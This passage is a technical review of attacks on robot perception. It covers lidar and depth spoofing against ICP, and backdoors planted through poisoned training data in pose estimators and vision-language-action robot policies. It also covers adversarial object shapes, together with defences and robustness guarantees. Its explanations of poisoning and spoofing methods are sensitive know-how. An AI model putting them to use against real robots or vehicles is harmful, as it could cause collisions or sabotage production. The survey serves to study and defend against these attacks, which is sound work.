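If an image is compatible with several poses, an estimator can return all of them or a probability distribution over them. An early example, *Explaining the Ambiguity of Object Detection and 6D Pose From Visual Data* (2018), predicted several poses per image and used their spread to detect ambiguity. It correctly classified more than 99% of unambiguous views but only 82% of ambiguous ones, so it would have treated about 18% of ambiguous views as having only one possible pose.

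*SE(3)-PoseFlow* (Jin, Funk and colleagues, 2025) starts from many random poses and uses a network to move each of them in steps towards a pose that fits the colour and depth data. The samples gather around a single pose if only one fits, but spread over the possible rotations if, for example, a mug's handle is out of view. A second network then generates grasps, and averaging its corrections over all the sampled poses favours grasps that suit all of them, which for the mug are grasps from above.

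They tested this on a real robot arm with 10 attempts per condition. With the handle out of view, planning from a single pose succeeded 6 times and planning from several poses 9 times. With the handle visible, they succeeded 9 and 10 times respectively. It makes sense that planning from several poses did better, but one mug and 10 attempts per condition are too few to measure the size of the benefit. *Shape Completion with Prediction of Uncertain Regions* (2023) takes a related approach and predicts the whole region that might contain the handle, so the gripper can avoid it.

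The robot can often choose a grasp without knowing which pose is true. As in the method of Naik and colleagues, it can add up the probabilities of the poses that a grasp suits. Closing a gripper on two opposite flats of the nut works in all six poses, so the total is 1 even though each pose has a probability of only 1/6. In *DA-GRD*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of total for an object that moved after the camera last saw it, where the uncertainty comes from the unseen movement rather than symmetry. The robot touches the object repeatedly and grasps once the total for some grasp reaches 0.70. In simulation, it lifted the object in 84.7% of trials, compared with 78.2% when it kept touching until the pose itself was settled.

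Estimators that return a single pose can also be adapted. *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (2026) builds a distribution around FoundationPose's estimate, draws poses from it, and scores each grasp by its average simulated success over those poses.

When no action suits enough of the poses, the robot can be set not to act. In *Object Pose Distribution Estimation for Determining Revolution and Reflection Uncertainty*, Hagelskjær, Arapis and colleagues (2025) did this with two parts of an injection device, using depth data without colour. The robot had to know which end was which and, for one part, its rotation as well. Their estimator gave an answer only if it was at least 99% confident. On 200 real examples of the first part, it answered which end was which in 87% of cases and was right every time. It gave a full pose in only 4.5%, because sensor noise obscured the small indent that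 shows the rotation. They note that for tasks with gears or nuts, a robot can accept any of several symmetric rotations.

An attacker could stop the production line by covering the indent so that the estimator refuses to give a pose, though this would not cause a wrong insertion if the estimator works properly. The tests did not include any attempt to make the estimator confident in a wrong pose.

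A robot can often resolve the ambiguity by looking again. *ActivePose* (2025) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a view is ambiguous, then moves the camera to a more informative one. Hagelskjær (2026), in *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties*, combines two fixed views by multiplying their distributions over the rotation θ:

p(θ | I₁, I₂) ∝ p(θ | I₁) · p(θ | I₂)

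The original system, which already used pose distributions, inserted 89% of parts correctly and needed 2.5 grasps per insertion. Moving each part to a separate tray before the final grasp raised the success rate to 100%, because the system could correct parts that had shifted during the first grasp, and cut the number of grasps to 2.25. Adding the second view saved time by reducing the number of grasps to 2.05.

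Multiplying the distributions from two views works well for a mug, because the second view may show the handle and rule out most of the remaining rotations, but it does not work for a pattern that repeats every 30 degrees. Both views give equal probability to the same 12 rotations, and so does their product. To choose among them, the robot needs evidence from outside the pattern, such as a mark on the object's side or a notch it can feel.

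## Point clouds altered to mislead geometric fitting

Depth cameras and lidar measure where surfaces are, so a printed pattern affects them much less than it affects a colour camera. An attacker can instead move, add or hide the measured points. Many estimators that use depth, including Flose and the later version of LINEMOD, finish by fitting the stored model to these points with ICP. Vehicles similarly find their position by fitting a lidar scan to a map, and the main published attacks on this kind of fitting target vehicles.

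### How ICP fits a model to measured points

ICP needs a rough starting pose, which usually comes from an earlier stage of the estimator. It then repeats two steps:

1. Place the model at the current pose and pair each measured point pᵢ with the nearest model point xᵢ.
2. Find the R and t that minimise Σ ‖Rxᵢ + t − pᵢ‖², the sum of squared distances between the pairs.

The second step has an exact solution. Let x̄ and p̄ be the averages of the paired model points and measured points. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix

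H = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(pᵢ − p̄)ᵀ = USVᵀ

into two orthogonal matrices, U and V, and a diagonal matrix S. The best pose is then

R = VDUᵀ and t = p̄ − Rx̄

where D is the identity matrix, with its last entry changed to −1 if R would otherwise be a mirror image. Neither step can increase the sum of squared distances, so ICP settles down, but it may settle on a wrong pose near a bad starting point.

If the rotation is fixed, the best translation is the average of pᵢ − Rxᵢ over all pairs. If an attacker moves one of ten correctly paired points by 100 mm, the estimated translation shifts by 100/10 = 10 mm. Moving the point by a metre would shift the translation by 100 mm, so a single point can cause an error of any size as long as its pairing stays the same. In a full run of ICP, the moved point may pair with a different part of the model in the next round, which can make the error smaller or larger.

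A common variant, point-to-plane ICP, counts only the part of each distance that lies along the surface normal nᵢ:

Σ ( nᵢ · (Rxᵢ + t − pᵢ) )²

A measured point can then slide along a flat surface at no cost, which usually helps ICP settle in fewer rounds.

### What a robust loss changes

Robust losses limit the influence of points that fit badly. Truncated least squares replaces each squared distance r² with min(r², c²), so a point further away than the cutoff c no longer pulls on the estimate. The Cauchy loss reduces a point's influence gradually, by giving it the weight

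w = 1 / (1 + (r/c)²)

With c = 10 mm, a point 100 mm away has a weight of about 0.01. In the example with ten points, moving one of them by 100 mm now shifts the estimate by only about 0.1 mm. Moving it by 10 mm shifts the estimate by about 0.6 mm, because the point keeps about half its weight. The attacker therefore does better by moving many points a small distance. If all ten points move 10 mm in the same direction, the estimate also moves 10 mm and every point fits perfectly.

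### A network trained to mislead ICP

In March 2024, Zhang, Laconte and colleagues, a separate group from the developers of U6DA, presented a neural network that learns such coordinated movements. *Prepared for the Worst* attacks the lidar localisation of vehicles, not object pose estimation. The group wanted to find the largest position error that corrupted measurements could cause at a given place, so that robots could avoid the most dangerous places.

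The network receives a scan and returns a version of it in which each point may have moved in any direction. It cannot add or remove points. Training minimises

L = −‖ρ‖ − ‖φ‖ + (10/N) Σ max(0, ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ − λ)²

where ρ and φ are ICP's position and rotation errors, with adjustable weights on their components, and xᵢ′ is the new place of scan point xᵢ. The last term penalises movements beyond a limit λ. For the vehicle data, Zhang and colleagues counted only horizontal position error. They used a differentiable version of ICP, so the network could learn from gradients how each movement changed the final pose. They first trained the network to reproduce scans unchanged, because scans that differed too much from the map gave no useful gradients.

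The attack targeted point-to-plane ICP with a Cauchy loss (c = 1 m) and a filter that discarded pairs of points more than 5 m apart. The scans came from Boreas, a dataset recorded by driving the same route repeatedly over a year. The researchers trained the network on 20,000 scans from two drives and tested it on four others, about 32 km in total, in snow and rain. ICP started from a pose that differed from the true one by up to 0.3 m along each axis and up to 10 degrees about each axis.

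Two simple attacks served as comparisons. One moved the whole scan by λ in a random horizontal direction, and the other moved each point by λ along the horizontal component of its surface normal. The table shows the average horizontal position error in metres, which was 0.07 m without an attack.

| Limit λ | Whole scan moved | Points moved along normals | Learned attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 m | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.86 |
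| 2 m | 2.17 | 2.50 | 3.21 |
| 3 m | 3.14 | 3.57 | 4.47 |
| 4 m | 4.12 | 4.49 | 5.49 |
| 5 m | 5.07 | 5.21 | 6.48 |

The learned attack caused a larger error than either simple attack in at least 88% of cases. Only a penalty enforces its limit on how far points can move, and some points exceeded that limit, so Zhang and colleagues let the simple attacks move points an extra 0.16 to 0.18 m. Much of the error can be produced without learning, though, since moving the whole scan by a metre already puts the estimate about a metre off.

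The error can exceed the distance any point moved because each wall fixes the position only in the direction it faces. If two walls meet at a right angle and the attacker moves each wall's points 1 m along its normal, the corner moves diagonally by √2 m, or about 1.41 m. If the normals are 60 degrees apart and the attacker moves one wall 1 m forwards and the other 1 m backwards, the corner moves by 1/sin 30° = 2 m.

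With λ = 1 m, the error was below 2.2 m at most places but reached 3 to 5 m at a few, typically near car parks with few landmarks. An earlier method calculates the worst error with a formula, assuming a single ICP step with known point pairs and no robust loss. It found larger errors than the network near buildings, but the network found larger ones in less structured places, so neither method gives a reliable upper limit on its own.

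These errors are for ICP alone. A complete vehicle would also track its own motion, which could reveal a sudden 2 m jump. The experiments also assumed an attacker who can move every point in the scan, and the training did not require the movements to be physically plausible.

### What would differ for an object on a table

Zhang and colleagues came closest to object pose in a test on 3D models, such as a bus and a motorbike, flattened to two dimensions. When trained to cause rotation errors, the network moved the motorbike's back wheel around the outline. They present these as individual examples, so the average errors in the table apply only to vehicles.

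Distances on a table are far smaller. An ICP stage for a 200 mm object might use a cutoff of a few millimetres, and a point moved by one metre would fall far outside that range. But smaller errors can also cause failure, as in the motor cap assembly that Hietanen and colleagues tested.

A depth camera captures only the near side of an object, which can leave some directions poorly constrained. Suppose it measures 980 points on the front face of a box and 20 on one side face. In point-to-plane ICP, the front face determines the box's distance but not its sideways position, which depends entirely on the other 20 points. If an attacker moves those 20 points, just 2% of the data, sideways by 5 mm, the estimate also moves by 5 mm. A robust loss does not help, because all 1,000 points fit the wrong pose.

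A robot working at a table may be able to catch a wrong pose by checking that the fitted model rests on the surface and matches the object's outline in the colour image. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a 5 mm sideways error at a distance of 800 mm moves the outline by almost 4 pixels, which a careful comparison might detect.

### False walls made with lasers

Attackers can also alter lidar data from the roadside. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker with a laser of their own can create false points or drown out real ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, developed a way to choose where to do this. Their score uses the matrix from ICP's update step:

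H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ

Jᵢ describes how the error at point i changes with the pose. The eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue is the direction in which the scan constrains the pose least. A point is important if it constrains the pose mainly in that direction, like the 20 points on the side of the box. An attack works best where many important points lie close together, because one device can alter only about 80 degrees of the view.

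In tests on a real vehicle, the attack caused position errors of at least 4.2 m, more than the width of a typical lane, with three localisation algorithms. The algorithms used lidar alone, without inertial sensors or satellite positioning. The attack works best in open areas, because among buildings the unaltered part of the scan usually still gives the right position.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that also works among buildings and indoors. It replaces the curved false wall of earlier attacks with a flat or right-angled one, whose points pull the estimate in more consistent directions. The wall also moves. Localisation programs discard pairs of points that are too far apart, so the wall must not move further than that limit between two scans. With a limit of 1 m and ten scans per second, the fastest allowed speed is 10 m/s. As with the Cauchy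 loss, the attack is most effective at a particular size of movement. In simulation, the largest errors occurred at 9.8 m/s with the 1 m limit and at 4.9 m/s with a 0.5 m limit.

In simulation, a stationary curved wall produced an error of at least 3 m in 22.8% of trials, while the new attack did so in 87.2%, averaged over three algorithms, two of which also use inertial data. In an indoor test with a real lidar, the success rate was close to 100%. But Nagata and colleagues processed each indoor recording 100 times with different random seeds, so this rate does not represent 100 separate attacks.

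Their defence compares the speed and direction from lidar with those from inertial sensors, and switches to inertial navigation when the two disagree. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it caught 97% of the spoofing errors. Lidars that randomise the timing of their pulses should also resist the attack. For a camera on a robot arm, the joint sensors could replace the inertial sensors in this comparison.

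### Hiding the points that matter most

Removing points needs less equipment. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered roadside objects with black cloth that absorbs more than 95% of the lidar's infrared light, so the lidar recorded almost no points from them. They mainly targeted three neural networks that align lidar scans by choosing matching points. The attacker runs a copy of the network to find the points it relies on most, then hides the regions around them.

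On the KITTI driving dataset, the researchers simulated hiding up to ten regions, each up to 3 m across. The average position error of one network, D3Feat, rose from 0.10 to 0.54 m. Another network, GeoTransformer, resisted milder attacks, but its error rose from 0.07 to 0.68 m under the strongest. Hiding random regions did less harm. In a road test, hiding one region raised GeoTransformer's error from 0.13 to 5.95 m for one pair of scans. The researchers had looked for a vulnerable pair beforehand, so the test shows how severe a failure can be but doesn't measure how often failures happen.

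They also removed six regions from the data used by Autoware, an open-source driving system that matches scans to a map without a neural network. The position error reached 0.5 m, and satellite positioning gradually corrected it after the vehicle left the area.

This attack would be easy to adapt to tabletop objects, because many depth cameras also use infrared light. An absorbing patch on a mug's handle could remove the handle from the point cloud without changing the mug's physical shape, leaving the mug's rotation ambiguous. The patch would still be visible in a colour image. Lao and colleagues suggest checking for places where an object appears in the camera image but the lidar returns few or no points.

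### When the estimate must be close to the truth

Experiments cannot show that no attack will work. Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, looks for conditions under which an estimate must be close to the truth even if an adversary chose some of the measurements. Carlone assumes that the adversary can see the good measurements and replace a certain share of all measurements with anything, and that each good measurement is within a known distance c of where the true pose would put it.

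The simplest guarantee is for maximum consensus, which looks for the pose that agrees with the most measurements to within c. RANSAC is a fast way to approximate it. For pairs of 3D points, the guarantee has two conditions: the good pairs must outnumber the bad ones by at least three, and no three of the good points may lie on a line. The error then satisfies

‖ŷ − y°‖ ≤ 2√d · c / σ

Here y° and ŷ are the true and estimated poses, each written as the nine entries of R and the three of t. The group size d can range from three to the difference between the numbers of good and bad pairs. For each group of d selected pairs, a singular value measures how tightly the group constrains the pose, and σ is the smallest of these values.

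The proof relies on the true and estimated poses agreeing with some of the same good pairs. Suppose there are 100 pairs, 52 good and 48 bad. The true pose agrees with the 52 good pairs, so the estimated pose, which agrees with the most pairs, must agree with at least 52. At most 48 of those can be bad, so at least four are good. Both poses place each of these four points within c of its measured position, so the two placements of each point are within 2c of each other. If the four points constrain the pose well, the two poses must be close.

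Carlone uses a plane-fitting example to show why the positions of the good points matter. Nine of 15 points are good and lie on the true plane, while the other six lie on a false one. But four of the good points are on the line where the planes cross, so they fit both. The false plane therefore fits ten points and the true plane nine, so choosing the plane that fits the most points gives the false one.

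The bound on the pose error has a similar weakness for flat objects. It treats the 12 numbers of the pose as independent, so if all the selected points are on one flat face, σ is zero and the formula gives no limit. Depth cameras often capture little more than one face of a box.

The guarantee also assumes that the pairs are fixed before the fit begins, so it applies to one fitting step and not to ICP's repeated pairing, in which moving one point can change many pairs. It also requires the best possible pose, which is hard to compute in general. Carlone uses a method that can often prove afterwards that it found the best pose, whereas RANSAC offers no such proof.

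In his tests on estimating a rotation from 50 pairs of directions, the version of the bound a user could compute was weaker than the obvious limit on how far apart two rotations can be. The actual errors with truncated least squares stayed below one degree. But the false measurements in that test were random, so a deliberate attack might have produced errors closer to the bound. Other guarantees in the work apply before anyone computes a pose, but they require calculations too large for current software.

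### When most of the points are false

Suppose that 40 points come from the true object and 60 from a copy displaced by 50 mm. Maximum consensus chooses the copy because its pose fits more points. Truncated least squares does too, because without noise the copy's pose has a loss of 40c² and the true pose has a loss of 60c². Both robust estimates are therefore off by the full 50 mm. With correct pairs and a fixed rotation, ordinary least squares would be off by 0.6 · 50 = 30 mm, although its pose would fit neither object.

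Geometry alone cannot distinguish the copy from the real part, because both sets of points exactly match the shape of the stored model. Any rule that chose the smaller set would fail when the larger one was real. An attacker could produce two such sets without altering any data, by partly covering the real part and placing a fully visible replica beside it.

Random errors are much less dangerous because they rarely agree, which is why Flose can tolerate so many wrong pairs. Carlone points out that consistent false measurements also occur without an attacker. If a large object moves in front of a robot's camera, most of the tracked points may be on that object, in which case the robot will misjudge its own motion.

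Once false measurements may form the majority, an estimator can only guarantee that the truth is somewhere in a list of answers. Carlone adapts a method that spreads weight over every large group of measurements that agree on a pose, then draws estimates from those groups. If 40% of the measurements are good, a list of 25 estimates contains one near the truth with probability at least

1 − (1 − 0.4/2)²⁵ ≈ 99.6%

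This guarantee holds only under strict conditions on the good measurements. In his tests, those conditions failed whenever more than half the measurements were false, so it has little practical use so far.

A simplified version, SLIDE, performed much better than the theory predicts. Carlone generated the false measurements from a second rotation, so that they agreed with each other. Truncated least squares switched to the wrong rotation once more than half the measurements were false. When 80% were false, the best estimate in SLIDE's list was still within 4 degrees of the truth on average. With five rotations that each produced a fifth of the data, SLIDE found all five to within 2.6 degrees. But these errors are for the best estimates in each list, which a robot could not identify without knowing the truth. SLIDE also took about three minutes to process 50 measurements, which is far too slow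 for most robots.

The robot still has to choose a pose from the list. A grasp that suits several poses may work for a mug with a hidden handle, but a gripper with 5 mm of clearance cannot use one grasp for two positions 50 mm apart. If the attacker injected false points into the sensor data, the robot could detect them by trying to touch the supposed object. A physical replica would pass that test, so the robot would need to check a property that the stored shape does not include, such as the part's weight or serial number.

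## Trigger objects planted through training data

*6DAttack*, released in December 2025 and published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, plants backdoors in 6-DOF pose estimators through their training data. The trigger can be an ordinary object such as a toy or a banana, and the estimator is supposed to work as usual when the trigger is absent. An earlier backdoor, *Invisibility Cloak* (2024), targeted the related task of human pose estimation by replacing the labelled positions of people's keypoints.

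### What the attacker can do

The attacker alters some of the images, depth maps and pose labels in a dataset and publishes it. Someone else downloads the dataset and trains an estimator on it in the usual way, and the attacker has no access to that training. Alternatively, the attacker can publish a model that already contains the backdoor. In both cases, someone must place the trigger object in front of the camera to activate the backdoor.

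The researchers poisoned between 5% and 20% of the training data. LINEMOD has about 1,200 images per object, and they trained on 80% of them, so 5% is about 50 images and 20% is about 190.

Smaller shares of poisoned data have been enough against end-to-end policies, which compute no explicit pose. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, added three poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones for a pick-and-place robot. A trigger word in the instruction then cut the robot's success rate to zero. They warn that open-source robotics projects place a lot of trust in data from their communities. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) uses a trigger object and poisons 1% of the data, after optimising the object's texture, position and size. 6DAttack did not optimise its triggers in this way.

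### Building a poisoned example

6DAttack used two artificial 3D models, a mouse and a Rubik's cube, and two real objects, a toy and a banana. The attacker renders the trigger into a training image and, for estimators that use depth, into the depth map as well. They then replace the target object's true pose with a false one, which differs from it by a fixed offset Δ. If Δ is a 4 × 4 matrix expressed in the object's own frame, the false label is

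T_false(camera ← object) = T(camera ← object) · Δ

An estimator that learns this label passes the offset on to the grasp:

T(base ← grasp) = T(base ← camera) · T(camera ← object) · Δ · T(object ← grasp)

If Δ is a 60 mm shift towards a mug's handle, the gripper lands 60 mm too far in that direction, whatever the camera's viewpoint. Such a consistent offset is hard to produce with a printed pattern, but here the training labels already contain the error needed for each view.

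### Why the offset must be consistent

PVNet needs false keypoints that fit together. For a false pose (R′, t′), the attacker can project every model keypoint Xₖ into the image and label each pixel's vote with the direction to the projected point:

uₖ′ = π(R′Xₖ + t′)

where π is the camera's projection. As Peng, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *PVNet*, the method intersects the votes from random pairs of pixels to find candidate positions for each keypoint, then counts the pixels that point towards each candidate to within about 8 degrees. If the false labels pointed to a different place for each pixel, few pixels would agree on any candidate.

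The keypoints must also keep their order, because PnP matches each image point to the model point with the same index. If the attacker swapped two keypoints or moved each in a random direction, no pose of the rigid model would fit them, whereas an ordered shift gives PnP points that fit the false pose. PVNet gives more weight to keypoints whose votes agree closely, so consistent false votes would get as much weight as true ones.

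6DAttack shifts the keypoints by a simple offset. The researchers acknowledge that this distorts the projection, so the shifted keypoints fit a false pose only approximately.

A backdoor attack on DenseFusion also needs a constant change of pose, even though the network has no keypoints. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained DenseFusion to minimise the ADD between the predicted and labelled poses. If the attacker moves the label of every triggered image 60 mm in the same direction, the best prediction on those images moves 60 mm in that direction too. If the directions were random and equally likely, the average loss would be smallest at the true position, so the network would learn to ignore the trigger.

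A constant offset also hides the attack from DenseFusion's own confidence score. For each pixel's prediction, the network outputs a confidence c and minimises

L · c − w log c, with w = 0.01

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = w/L. If L is in metres, a typical loss of 10 mm gives a confidence of 1, and a loss of 60 mm gives about 0.17. Random labels would therefore lower the confidence on triggered images. With a constant offset, the network can fit the false labels about as well as the true ones, so a robot that rejects low-confidence estimates would probably accept the false pose.

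### Causing an error and choosing it

6DAttack reports an attack success rate of 100% for every poisoned model. An attack counts as successful if the estimate exceeds all four error limits: an ADD of 10% of the object's diameter, 5 cm in position, 5 degrees in rotation and 5 pixels in the image. Any pose this wrong counts, whether or not it is the one the attacker chose. Models trained on clean data scored 0%, so the trigger object alone does not cause such errors.

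The attacker's control over the pose needs a separate measure, the percentage of triggered images in which the ADD between the estimated pose and the attacker's chosen pose is below 10% of the object's diameter. The table compares this percentage with ordinary ADD accuracy on clean images, also given as a percentage, for models trained with and without poisoned data.

| Estimator and object | Trigger | Poisoned data | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy, poisoned model | Attacker's pose |
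|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DenseFusion, cracker box | mouse | 5 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 56.23 |
| DenseFusion, cracker box | mouse | 15 | 100.00 | 99.86 | 97.70 |
| DenseFusion, pitcher | banana | 15 | 99.85 | 99.85 | 95.44 |
| PoseDiffusion, apple | Rubik's cube | 5 | 71.79 | 71.29 | 70.79 |
| PVNet, can | mouse | 15 | 54.39 | 17.99 | 15.48 |
| PVNet, cat | mouse | 5 | 38.13 | 30.12 | 3.67 |
| PVNet, cat | toy | 10 | 38.13 | 54.03 | 36.13 |
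| PVNet, cracker box | Rubik's cube | 20 | 53.92 | 42.11 | 37.50 |

With 15% poisoned data, the attacker had nearly complete control over DenseFusion by this measure. Control over PVNet ranged from 3.67% to 37.50%. In the worst case for the attacker, about 96% of triggered images produced a large error, but not the intended one. Such errors could stop a production line or cause a collision, but they would not reliably send the gripper to a chosen place.

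Even the control over DenseFusion was fairly coarse. At 15%, only 53.66% of the triggered estimates for the cracker box were within both 5 cm and 5 degrees of the attacker's target pose. That might be enough to get a part inserted backwards, but it would not be enough to shift a grasp by exactly 20 mm.

The attack success rate also leaves out small errors that could ruin precise work. A 20 mm offset is below the 5 cm limit, so it would not count as a success, but it would cause a failure in the motor cap assembly studied by Hietanen and colleagues.

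DenseFusion was the most resistant of the six estimators to U6DA's pixel changes, so resistance to altered images does not guarantee resistance to poisoned training data.

PoseDiffusion differs because it estimates camera poses from several photographs, and its dataset, CO3D, supplies camera poses. When 5% of its training data was poisoned, it produced the attacker's pose on triggered images almost as often as it produced the correct pose on clean ones. The researchers tested it only on apples.

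### Weak baselines and losses on clean images

The PVNet models in *6DAttack* performed poorly even without poisoning, with ADD accuracy of 54.39% for the can and 38.13% for the cat. Peng and colleagues reported 95.47% and 79.34%. They trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and added 20,000 synthetic images per object, while *6DAttack* lists only 5 epochs.

6DAttack argues that the attacker's control depends on the accuracy of the underlying model. Its image-based results support this. With 20% poisoned data, PVNet placed the can within 5 pixels of the attacker's pose in 67.37% of triggered images, but met the ADD limit in only 18.01%. The unpoisoned model had a similar gap on clean images, with 98.74% within 5 pixels and 54.39% within the ADD limit. Poor depth estimates would produce both gaps. A better-trained PVNet might therefore be easier to control, but the experiments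 did not include one.

The attack's success also depended on the trigger object. For the cat with 10% poisoned data, the toy trigger produced the attacker's pose in 36.13% of triggered images, and the mouse trigger did so in 7.12%. *6DAttack* does not explain the difference.

According to the paper's abstract, the effect on clean data is negligible. This is roughly true of DenseFusion's ADD accuracy but not of PVNet's. PVNet's clean accuracy on the can fell from 54.39% to 17.99% with 15% poisoned data, a loss that an ordinary test before deployment would reveal. With 20% poisoned data, it was higher, at 28.87%, and the cat's accuracy with the toy trigger rose after poisoning. These irregular changes suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, so small differences between these models mean little.

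DenseFusion also lost accuracy by stricter measures. The share of clean cracker box images with errors below both 5 cm and 5 degrees fell from 100% to 91.46% at 15% and to 81.41% at 20%. An attacker who seeks more control therefore runs a higher risk of discovery.

### Retraining on clean data

The researchers tested one defence, retraining a poisoned LINEMOD model on different amounts of clean data. The retrained model's estimates on triggered images moved away from the attacker's pose but did not return to the correct one, and the attack success rate stayed the same.

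Clean images contain no trigger, so retraining on them does not directly penalise wrong answers when the trigger is present. If the model already handles clean images well, this retraining tends to change it little. Training on images that show the trigger with the correct pose would penalise those errors directly, but the defender would first have to know what the trigger is.

The test used a model trained with 5% poisoned data. At that level, the LINEMOD models produced the attacker's pose in only 3.67% to 20.78% of triggered images even before the defence, so the test does not show how retraining would affect a precisely controlled backdoor such as DenseFusion's.

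Retraining worked much better in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which studied networks that estimate where a person is looking. It reduced the average error on triggered images from 15.90 to 4.32, while fine-pruning, a defence developed for classifiers, left the error at 16.82. The two studies' tasks, triggers and networks differ too much to explain why retraining succeeded here but failed against 6DAttack.

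### Defences that 6DAttack did not test

Du and colleagues' own method, DRMGuard, tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger by training a second network to make small changes to clean images so that the estimator gives nearly the same output for all of them. If very small changes are enough, DRMGuard classifies the estimator as backdoored. Its detection accuracy ranged from 70% to 100% across four datasets of gaze and head pose. DRMGuard then retrains the backdoored estimator on the changed images with their correct labels, which reduced the gaze error to 3.29.

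The method assumes that a triggered model always gives one fixed answer, whereas 6DAttack adds a fixed offset to an answer that still varies. If an object's true distance ranges from 600 to 1,000 mm and the backdoor adds 60 mm, the triggered estimates range from 660 to 1,060 mm and vary just as much as before. A version for 6DAttack would have to look for a change x′ of each image x that shifts all the estimates equally, for instance by minimising the variance of

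t(x′) − t(x)

where t(x) is the estimated position, with a similar term for rotation.

A defender could also look for false labels before training by rendering the stored model at each labelled pose and comparing its outline with the object in the image. The backdoors caused errors of more than 5 cm and 5 pixels, so the false labels were probably far enough off for this check to find many of them. Smaller offsets would be harder to distinguish from ordinary labelling errors.

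Another defence is to remove the trigger from the camera image. DenseFusion's pose stage receives only a rectangular crop around the object and the depth points inside the object's mask, so a trigger outside the crop cannot affect that stage directly. Blanking everything outside the mask would also hide a trigger inside the crop but beside the object. The estimator would need training on images blanked this way, and the defence would fail if the trigger touched the object and the mask included both. The segmentation network could also contain a backdoor.

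### From dataset images to a real robot

6DAttack inserted its triggers into dataset images. The researchers did not place a trigger object in front of a robot's camera or measure any grasps, so the results do not show how often the backdoor would work under new lighting, or when the trigger is partly hidden or far from the target. They also tested only the exact triggers used in training, so it is unclear whether similar objects would set off the backdoor. If any banana did, an ordinary user could discover the backdoor by accident.

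Experiments on end-to-end policies show that physical trigger objects can work on real robots. In *AttackVLA* (2025), the trigger was a blue cube combined with a phrase in the instruction. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used common workshop objects as triggers on two industrial arms. Five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, were poisoned to make the robots drop a part while lifting it. With the trigger in view, the attacks succeeded in 8 to 10 of 10 runs per task and robot. Without the trigger, the robots completed their normal tasks equally often.

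Retraining on clean data failed here as well. The attack still worked in 3 or 4 of 5 runs, and the robot never completed its task with the trigger present. A second defence erased suspicious regions of the image away from the objects involved in the task. The robot then completed the task in 5 of 5 runs, although the same table lists one successful attack in five, which cannot have come from the same runs. On a small onboard computer, the robot completed 29 task cycles in ten minutes with this defence and 32 without it. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) also removes triggers from the input of robot policies, using real grasping data with a bottle cap, a block and a checkerboard image as triggers.

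Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around their defence by putting the trigger on the object the robot handles, where erasing it would also erase part of the object. They expect such a trigger to be less reliable, because the arm and the object's movement would often hide it. This would hinder an attack on a pose estimator much less, because the estimator usually needs only one image, taken before the arm moves in.

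## Object shapes searched for until the robot fails

A grasp recorded on a stored model can fail even at the correct pose if the real object's shape puts the fingers on a slope or too far from the centre of mass. Researchers have written programs that search for such shapes. They have attacked grasp planners and learned policies, not 6-DOF pose estimators, but some of those planners and policies also assume that the object's shape never changes.

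### Difficult shapes before 2025

Early test sets used shapes that people picked because they looked hard to grasp. For *Dex-Net 2.0*, Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed eight objects with features such as smooth curves and narrow openings. They compared a neural network that plans grasps from depth images with a system that aligned a stored model to the depth data using ICP and then looked up a precomputed grasp. The awkward shapes did little harm to the model-based system as long as it had the right model. With stored models of all eight objects, it succeeded in 95% of 80 attempts, with median pose errors of 4.5 mm and 3.5 degrees. On ten unfamiliar household objects, it had to use the most similar models in its database and succeeded in only 52% of 50 attempts, while the network succeeded in 80%.

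The network had trained on the eight printed objects. *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (Morrison, Corke and Leitner, 2018) tested a network that had not trained on them. It grasped them successfully in 84% of attempts, compared with 92% for household objects.

*Adversarial Grasp Objects* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial grasp object as one that is physically similar to a given object but much harder for a particular grasping policy to hold. A two-finger gripper needs two roughly opposite faces to press on. With a friction coefficient μ, a finger slips if the face is tilted by more than arctan μ from facing it squarely, which is about 31 degrees for μ = 0.6. Two of the paper's algorithms moved mesh vertices on such pairs of faces, and a third generated new shapes with a neural network. Random vertex movements reduced graspability by 32% for bottles and 12% for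 intersecting prisms, while the neural network reduced it by 17% and 36%, respectively. Futurism's *Hot Potato* reported that most people can pick up the objects easily.

Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2020), in *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset*, used simulated evolution to produce 2,331 shapes of varying complexity and difficulty, and chose 49 to print. Their 2018 network succeeded in 69% of attempts on the seven easiest printed shapes and 40% on the seven hardest. These shapes are the same for every robot, so they may miss the weaknesses of a particular policy.

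### Bending a mesh without breaking it

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for new shapes for each policy they test. The search starts from the mesh of an object that the policy handles well. The program moves some of the mesh's vertices, called handle points, and keeps others, called anchor points, in place. The rest of the surface has to follow smoothly.

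Each triangle of the mesh has a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how it should stretch and turn. Given all these matrices J, the program computes the vertex positions V that match them best:

V* = argmin_V ‖LV − ∇ᵀAJ‖² + λ‖KₐV − Tₐ‖²

L, ∇ and A are fixed matrices computed from the original mesh. The first term is small if the triangles deform as J specifies. In the second term, Kₐ selects the anchor points, Tₐ holds their required positions, and λ sets how strictly the anchors must stay there. The program adjusts J by gradient descent until the handles are close to their target positions. Neighbouring triangles share vertices, so moving a handle bends the surrounding surface instead of pulling out a single spike.

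A vision-language model can choose the handles. It receives four views of the object with numbered points and proposes groups of points to move. It then ranks the groups by how realistic the resulting object would be and how likely it is to make the policy fail. This worked poorly for parts such as USB plugs, so a person can also choose the handles.

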